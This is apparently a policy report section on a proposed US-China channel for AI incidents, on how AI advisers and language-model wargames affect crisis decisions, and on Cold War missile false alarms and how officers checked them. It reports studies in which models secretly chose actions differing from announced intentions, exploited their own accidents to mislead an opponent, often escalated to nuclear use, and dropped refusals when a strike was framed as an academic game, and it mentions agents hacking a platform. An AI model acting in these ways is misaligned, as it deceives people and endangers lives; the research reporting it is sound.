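The two governments can start a new body quickly and report on it publicly, as they did with the Board of Trade. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, it began operating in September, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's Commerce Ministry announced that meeting and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The governments may have good reasons to be more discreet about AI, but an unannounced channel is of little use to an officer who urgently needs to know which number to call.

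### What remains unsettled

Officials have hinted at some of the missing terms but have publicly settled few of them. The table shows where the terms stood in early December 2026 and what each gap would mean for the drone boat, though the last column is a judgement.

| Question | What officials have stated publicly | Consequence for the drone boat |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the channel? | No office named on either side | The American team does not know which Chinese office will receive its alert |
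| What triggers it? | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent has spoken of serious incidents and of threats to national security | Washington may decide that a stray boat is not serious until it hits something |
| How quickly must an alert go out? | Bessent expects prompt notice; no time limit is known | An alert that is prompt by office standards could arrive after the collision |
| Does it cover military systems? | Not stated; the planned military memorandum is a separate commitment | The boat could fall under either arrangement, or neither |
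| Must the other side reply? | No such duty is known | The Americans may not learn whether anyone has read the message |
| What happens after an alert? | Not stated | Nobody is obliged to pass the warning to the Chinese captain |

Who operates the channel affects most of the other questions. Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiated it, are both economic officials. That may mean civilian agencies will run it, or it may only reflect that the two men already met regularly about trade. If the US Treasury received a Chinese alert, it would have to pass it to the Pentagon or the White House before anybody could act. He Lifeng's staff would face a longer route, because a report about a foreign naval vessel normally goes through the military and party bodies that advise Xi.

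The two governments will find it hard to agree on whether the channel should cover weapons, because either choice creates a problem. Including weapons would make the channel useful in the most dangerous cases, but it would also involve both defence establishments, which are secretive and tend to suspend contact. Leaving them out would make agreement easier, but the American team would have to decide, before sending anything, whether the boat was a military problem or a software problem, when it is both.

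### Is a loose agreement a sensible start?

The argument for starting with a loose arrangement is that neither side has to trust the other first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system only requires the two governments to recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. He thought it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects the substance to come only after the two sides trust each other more. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

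Loose wording also has practical advantages. If negotiators had insisted on defining an "AI incident" in September, they might not yet have agreed on whether it includes surveillance, copied models or submarines. An undefined term also lets a cautious official send a warning about something nobody foresaw. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the attention to working-level contact and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Stability would then depend less on the two leaders' friendship.

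Critics reply that the agreement offers little to build on. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the day after the summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, argues that the countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common idea of how to respond. One of them could then mistake a technical fault for an attack, even after a warning. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks an alert system is well within the two governments' reach but doubts that they will use it effectively. He also notes that the system has no role for private companies. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.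 If such a swarm entered a Chinese network, Washington could not warn Beijing until the company had told Washington.

Competition could also leave the agreement without substance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent described the understanding on military AI in an interview, and in the same interview called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who heard both messages might wonder whether reporting a flaw in a Chinese model would bring help or new sanctions.

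The record since 2023 favours the critics. The Woodside commitment was also loose, and it led to one day of talks in Geneva. The 2026 agreement improved on it by setting a month for the next exchange, but that month has passed and none is publicly known to have taken place. Sun thinks the system would help in the first stage of a crisis if the two sides designated points of contact, classified incidents and agreed on emergency procedures, but the governments have published none of these.

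The two governments can reasonably leave the definition of an incident open for a year or two, because experience may show what belongs in it. They have much less reason to delay choosing the operators. Each government could name an office, give the other its contact details and promise to acknowledge messages, without revealing a secret or settling what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up much of their time, but naming two offices would not take long.

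## How does AI-generated information affect people deciding in a crisis?

An AI system can influence a crisis decision even when a human makes it. In experiments, people sometimes gave up a correct judgement because an AI system disagreed, though they usually kept their own answer. Language models that play leaders or advisers often recommend nuclear threats, and their recommendations can change when researchers ask the same question again. But none of these experiments measured whether an AI adviser changes what a real crisis committee decides.

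### Where AI output enters a decision

AI output can reach people at five points between the first radar contact and the final decision. The table describes these points, using hypothetical errors from the drone boat case as examples.

| Use | What the software produces | A possible error in the drone boat case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | One picture of the scene, combined from radar, cameras, satellites and radio signals | It merges the boat with a fishing vessel nearby, so the boat seems to have a crew |
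| Target identification | A label for an object, such as "hostile" or "civilian" | It marks the drifting boat as a probable attack |
| Intelligence summary | A short text drawn from many reports | It omits the American message that the boat has malfunctioned |
| Forecast | An estimate of what the opponent will do next | It predicts that a US destroyer is coming to fight, when the ship is coming to recover the boat |
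| Recommended options | Possible responses, often with their likely consequences | It leaves out moving the Chinese ship out of the way |

One error can lead to others. If the target-recognition software wrongly labels the boat, a summary may repeat the label, and a list of options may then be based on the assumption of an attack. A senior official in Beijing who sees all three could think that three sources agree, when all three depend on the same mistake.

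The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days.

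Language models are a newer tool for this work, and one helped produce the false cargo report of spring 2026. Elbaum and Panter (2025) wrote in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that American national security agencies had begun to use business versions of public chatbots, and that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action.

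Much less is public about China, including which AI systems, if any, supply information to Xi in a crisis. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, reports that in 2020 the party made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of its plan to modernise the PLA. It also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically. That shows research interest, but generating simulations for training is very different from advising the Central Military Commission.

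### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.

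After answering, participants in most rounds received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed it more often when the aircraft was harder to identify.

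People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI system's advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. If the same pattern holds in government, an official who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied how it fails may be a greater risk than a colleague who avoids it.

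Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The main results also combine the nine countries, so they do not show whether Chinese participants relied on AI more than Americans did. Survey participants did not risk punishment by superiors for misidentifying an aircraft, whereas officials in a crisis might.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI system's advice. When that advice was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of participants from the public followed it, compared with 8.3% of the cadets.

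The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, and whether it was human or AI made little difference. This is a sensible way to treat advice, and military training may explain it, but the researchers could not prove that. The public, with whom the cadets were compared, had also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

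Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of cases roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include participants who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Aversion to automated advice can still kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the same paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement. In the drone boat case, a Chinese captain could make the same mistake by firing after his software had correctly marked the boat as adrift.

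Better software may make automation bias worse, because operators get little practice in doubting a warning system that has been right for five years. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Neither experiment tested what happens when a machine misses something. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so nobody could fail to act because the software gave no alert. That gap matters for early warning, since Chinese military writers seem to worry more about missed attacks than false alarms.

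### Language models as advisers

A target-recognition system identifies objects, while a language model can also recommend how to respond to them. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' recommendations with those of 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels.

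The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the president had used the weapon regardless of what the team had advised, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The team then had to respond to Beijing's reaction. The researchers later had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same game.

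GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

Describing the weapon as highly accurate or its crew as well trained did not significantly change the experts' recommendations. The West Point cadets did respond to information about testing, but they were identifying aircraft, not advising a president.

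OpenAI replaced all three models long ago, so these results are out of date. The wargame is still the closest experiment to the drone boat case, because its participants had to decide what to do after a faulty American machine encountered Chinese vessels.

Wargames are too slow to repeat for every new model, so *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiple-choice test. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions. They tested seven models: two versions of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B.

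Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Llama recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If the United States and China had both used these models in the same crisis, the United States might have received more aggressive advice. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested.

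Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, two of the researchers used this work in a CSIS commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, to argue that Trump and Xi should agree on common tests for AI models. They singled out Chinese models, reporting that Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. They also previewed a nuclear study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time.

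*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, does not support that last figure. Every model it tested recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. The commentary described seven models and the August study tested eight, so the researchers may have changed the test in between. The study is the better guide because it includes its questions and data. The commentary's main proposal, that governments test any AI system before it supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions, does not depend on the disputed figure.

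The researchers wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked each model to choose among five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. The study also asked about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

The models selected threats far more often than strikes. GLM had the highest rate of selecting a nuclear threat or nuclear use, at 23% of its answers, and ERNIE had the lowest, at 8%. Both models are Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to where a model was developed.

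The models' answers were also inconsistent. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question, and how often its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
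| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |

DeepSeek might advise a crisis team to threaten nuclear war, then give different advice when asked again a minute later. Consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

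The models' advice also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States, while the rate for China was just below Britain's. Some of these differences may reflect real policy. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The 2025 benchmark found more aggressive advice for the United States, but it tested older models on conventional force, so the two results are hard to compare.

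### Language models as leaders

Models have chosen much more extreme actions when researchers had them play leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

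Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because an accident built into the game's rules escalated a move that was already nuclear. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under time pressure, using nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, officials who had tested an AI adviser only in unhurried exercises could not assume that it would give the same advice with twenty minutes left to decide.

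The game's accidents are the part most relevant to the drone boat. The game occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. The other side saw an escalation and could not tell that it was unintended. Some models then tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use that impression to secure territory. Chinese officials who suspect Washington of exploiting a "malfunction" would worry about this behaviour.

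The games also show how a forecast can fail. In one, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns. Gemini noted this and predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign. A forecast based on an opponent's past behaviour is least reliable when the opponent's situation has changed, as it often has in a crisis.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models from the same three companies are newer ones, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. None of the studies described here tested them. Whether they are more or less restrained cannot be inferred from the older results.

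### What the model studies leave open

In Payne's game, the models played leaders who had no staff to object and nobody to consult, which is a different job from advising a committee. The game also had a winner, which gave players a reason to press on, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The high rates of nuclear use under those rules do not show how often the same models would recommend a nuclear strike to a worried official who asked for ways to calm things down.

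The nuclear benchmark is closer to advice, but it leaves out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Human experts did not answer the same questions, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. All the questions were in English, although a model advising Beijing would probably work in Chinese.

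In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study cited by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The study gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so the refusals were a weak safeguard.

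Elbaum and Panter draw a more hopeful conclusion from this sensitivity. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat an earlier wargame in which a language model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to de-escalate lowered the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the model's "temperature", which makes its answers less random, lowered the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%.

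Elbaum and Panter conclude from this evidence that it is premature to restrict language models in national security work. They tested only one small model, starting from a neutral situation, so the exact reductions may not carry over to stronger models or to a crisis already under way. But their concern about the other studies is reasonable. Jensen and colleagues ran their nuclear benchmark at a temperature of 1, the setting at which Elbaum and Panter saw the most escalation and the widest spread of results. A lower setting might have made the eight models look steadier.

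Being able to steer a model this easily is also dangerous. If a 50-word instruction can make a model more cautious, another of the same length can probably make it more aggressive, and a committee that sees only the model's recommendation would not know which instruction its staff had used.

Another weakness of games between models, *The Prompt War* (2025) argues, is that they produce patterns too complicated to reveal what drives a decision. The paper favours simpler experiments that vary a few features of a scenario, such as how widely other countries condemn an intervention. These experiments identify causes more clearly, but they leave out the back-and-forth that makes a crisis hard to control. Researchers need both kinds of study, though neither shows a model's advice to the officials who would have to use it.

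### What AI advice could do to a group

An AI adviser may help a committee by raising options nobody else has thought of. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought technology and regional experts together to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI assistant could challenge leaders' assumptions, argue against the preferred plan and check that the group had considered every major alternative. It could also help people who fix on the first option they hear or give too much weight to the latest report.

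Using AI to suggest options could be especially useful in Beijing, where Xi's advisers have good reason not to disagree with him. Because an AI assistant has no career to risk, it could list moving a ship out of the way as an option even when every officer in the room expected Xi to want a firm response. In Washington, an assistant could supply some of the ideas that used to come from policy staff the National Security Council has lost.

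The same assistant could also narrow the discussion. If members think its answer is better informed than their own, they may all move towards it, especially when time is short. One participant in the Carnegie workshop compared having an AI system at the table to having Henry Kissinger there. An analyst willing to contradict a colleague might hesitate to contradict Kissinger. If the assistant's answer matches what the leader already wants, the group has one more reason not to object.

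How an AI assistant affects decision-makers depends heavily on who builds it. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to develop the best systems, which in Washington probably means the Pentagon. The Pentagon's assumptions could then shape the options even when the secretary of state chairs the meeting. In Beijing, officers who want to please Xi might set up the system to please him too.

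Adding more AI advisers would not necessarily help. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model simulate a team's discussion, the members gave short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. Newer models may argue better, but several copies of one model could still overlook the same things.

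The Carnegie experts wanted to know how their hypothetical AI assistant worked and why it made its recommendations, and they compared its advice with that of the people in the room rather than simply accepting it. Groups should do this, but it takes time. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore think AI may slow decisions down, although people usually expect it to speed them up. Their evidence is one workshop, with no comparison group working without the assistant.

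AI advice is most likely to broaden a discussion when the members have used the system before, know where it fails and have time to question it. In the drone boat case, those conditions could hold months before a collision, when a committee approves the standing orders, or in the days after one, but they would not hold in the last twenty minutes before it.

AI can also lead a group to misread the other side, even if the group doesn't use AI itself. When the Carnegie experts considered a scenario in which China had handed some decisions to an AI system, they found it very hard to tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a particular move. People already tend to see an opponent's actions as more planned than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that leaders would mistake a malfunction for something the system's designers intended.

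In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, participants were more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed Americans when it involved an adversary's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only a human operator. If Chinese leaders react the same way, the true explanation for a fatal collision, that a boat's software failed and nobody ordered the boat to approach, could make them angrier than news of a sailor's mistake.

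## How could a crisis team check an AI-generated warning before acting on it?

A crisis team can check an AI-generated warning by looking for evidence that the AI system did not use. American officers checked missile warnings this way during the Cold War, and declassified records show how they caught several false alarms. Their computers were far simpler than today's AI systems, but the officers had much the same problem as the crew of the Chinese coast guard ship. A screen showed an attack, and they had minutes to decide whether it was real.

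### The missile-warning conferences

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and, minutes later, ground radars to track the missile itself. Other sources of heat can fool a satellite, but radar will not find a missile to track. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how officers at four command posts compared what they saw. The posts included those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed the data, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

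The officers conferred by phone at three levels. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started measures to protect American forces. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first nine months of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

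One of the four alarms came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo written that day, he recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered raising the alert but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line immediately, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

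A warning can also be partly right. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one could have been heading towards Alaska or the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in the Soviet Far East, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

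### How officers caught the false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers, which showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Officers elsewhere received data directly from the satellites and radars as well as NORAD's processed picture. Within a minute they noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no launches, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos. The military had already begun to respond. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

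The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) retells a story about that day from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was one minute from phoning President Jimmy Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates sets the story at three in the morning, but Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alarm started shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have confused two incidents.

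Officers knew within minutes that the attack was not real, but they had much more trouble finding out why the computers had shown it. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure or tell whether a person or a computer had caused it. A crisis team can also determine that a warning is false long before it can explain the error.

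The June 1980 alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 3 June the bomber command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's own screens showed nothing, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

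The error was apparent because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again and the crews started their engines again.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was a closer call, because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to go against his instructions. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, and its computers rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Other specialists told him they had seen no missiles, but the rules required him to rely on the computer. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) gives his main reason for doubt as the belief that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that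 he was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so easily. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

| False alarm | Cause | Time to judge it false | Time until it was over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack in the live computers | Under six minutes | About the same |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Minutes | 32 minutes |
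| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Minutes | 17 minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | Under five minutes | 23 minutes, when no missile had landed |

The figure for November 1979 comes from the defence secretary, Harold Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The times for June 1980 come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June the officers took slightly longer to close the incident than a missile from the Soviet Union would have taken to arrive, but they had stopped believing in the attack much earlier.

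Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machine's error. But Congress's auditors testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985). Both judgements can be true, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension.

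The errors of June 1980 were also easy to spot, because the chip produced nonsense. The false cargo report of spring 2026 was different, because a language model can produce a consistent, well-written account of something that never happened. A crisis team therefore can't assume a false report will look wrong.

### A checking procedure in six steps

The procedure proposed below combines lessons from these alarms with the rules American intelligence analysts follow. Neither government has publicly adopted anything like it for AI-generated information.

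1. Record the original output. The team saves exactly what the system produced, the time, the question somebody asked it, and the model's version and settings. A language model may give a different answer a minute later, and a summary can lose its qualifications as people pass it on. NORAD kept no records of false computer messages before June 1980, so it could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.
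2. Identify the model and its data. The team finds out which sensors or documents the system used and whether anyone was running a test.
3. Seek a source that shares neither the model nor the data. For the drone boat, this could be a sailor with binoculars. For the cargo report, it could be the ship's loading documents, or an analyst who reads the original intelligence without seeing the summary.
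4. Test for forgery or tampering. Specialists check whether somebody altered a file, broke into the network or sent false signals to a sensor. If the warning came as a message from the other government, an officer calls back on a number agreed beforehand.
5. State confidence and dissent. The team writes down how likely it thinks the warning is to be true, how good the evidence is, and who disagrees and why.
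6. Pass up both the finding and what is unknown. The committee gets a few lines on each, with the time of the next update.

The third step is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. Asking a second language model is a weak check if it draws on the same documents as the first. *Beyond Accusation* (Dong, 2026) warns that future influence operations may target AI models as well as people by filling the internet with material that the models later repeat. Two models from different companies could then agree on a falsehood because both drew on the same material.

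The other government may have the best evidence, but its data are a poor independent check. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews, and Washington later proposed a joint centre for sharing warning data. Forden objected that Russia would never trust the United States to pass on signs of its own attack. A Chinese team would have the same doubt about American data showing that the drone boat was out of control, so it would need its own observations of the boat.

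The last two steps draw on ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which apply across the American intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations and point out gaps. They must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. A note about the boat might read: "The boat is probably adrift after a software fault. Our confidence is low because we have received no data from it for nine minutes. One of our five analysts suspects a hack."

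A machine's rating of its own warning can't replace that judgement. Odom heard officers repeat that they had "high confidence in the system" while it reported a missile that did not exist, and Petrov's computers gave a false alert their top rating.

The standards have weaknesses too. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about what qualifies as "high" or "moderate" confidence, and that senior readers found the labels confusing. Careful wording helps a committee see how strong the evidence is, but does not improve the evidence. The mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, for example, also contained statements of confidence.

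Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from that of responding, because the two involve different judgements under great pressure. A crisis team could apply this principle by sending its finding before its list of options. If both arrive together, members who favour a forceful response may be quicker to accept the evidence.

### What a second warning is worth

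An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the second source is independent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the cases a warning system examines involves a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of all other cases.

In a million cases there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would therefore be real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of attack. The same calculation as a formula is:

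(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

An officer who knows only that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily assume that a warning has a 99% chance of being real. The next table shows how adding a second system of the same quality would change the result.

| Second system | What it shows | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | Alarm | About 99% |
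| Fully independent | No alarm | About 0.1% |
| Shares the first system's flaw, so they always err together | Alarm | About 9% |
| Repeats one in ten of the first system's false alarms | Alarm | About 50% |

If the two systems always err together, the second alarm adds no information. Even a small overlap in their errors greatly weakens the evidence. If the second system repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the chance of an attack after two alarms falls from 99% to about half. A team will rarely know the exact overlap between two AI systems, so it should treat their agreement cautiously unless it knows that their data came from different sources.

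The second row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when working sensors detected no attack, which showed that the alarms were false. A lack of detections from a second source is evidence against an attack only if that source could have detected one by then. Soviet ground radars gave at most about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so they could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack in Petrov's first five minutes.

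A second source can use the same technology as the first, as long as it avoids the first one's flaw. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from another angle. According to Forden and colleagues, at least one of the two views would then always be free of reflected sunlight.

In the example, requiring alarms from both independent systems would raise the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. Chinese military writers who worry more about missed attacks than false alarms might reject such a rule. Brown had a related worry after June 1980, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

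The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 matters just as much, and nobody can measure it. If it were 1 in 100, perhaps because the two countries were already close to war, the first alarm alone would mean a 91% chance of a real attack. An official who believes war is coming will therefore find the same alarm far more convincing than a colleague who does not. The team should say how likely it thought an attack was before the alarm, so the committee can question that assumption separately.

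Numbers are also safer than words for reporting these probabilities. On the American intelligence scale, a 9% chance counts as "very unlikely", which might reassure a reader who would be alarmed by a 9% chance of nuclear attack. The scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for the 0.1% chance that remains when an independent system detects nothing.

### Checking a video while the public watches

Forging a video takes minutes, but professional forensic examination takes days or weeks, according to Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University. Within hours, people who distrust the other country can take an unverified clip for an operation ordered by that country's government.

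The team should therefore start with checks that do not depend on the video file. For the fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, staff would first save the earliest copy they can find and note which account posted it. They may never learn which AI model made it, if any did, but they can check whether the event happened. An American representative in Taipei could ask to see the president in person, and other officials could look for footage of the same street from other cameras. These checks might take an hour.

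The team can run technical checks at the same time. Some cameras and editing programs attach a provenance record to a file, a digitally signed note of the file's origin and edits. An intact record helps the team trace a video to its source, but screenshots and fresh uploads often lose the record, so its absence proves little. A video with a valid signature can still mislead, because somebody could have staged the scene or posted old footage with a new caption. Forgery detection software also makes mistakes, and two detectors trained on the same examples may make the same ones.

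Dong wants American and Chinese provenance standards to work together, so that each side can read the other's labels. This would help with ordinary AI-made clips whose makers left the label in place, but much less when a forger has removed the label or when one government suspects the other of making the video.

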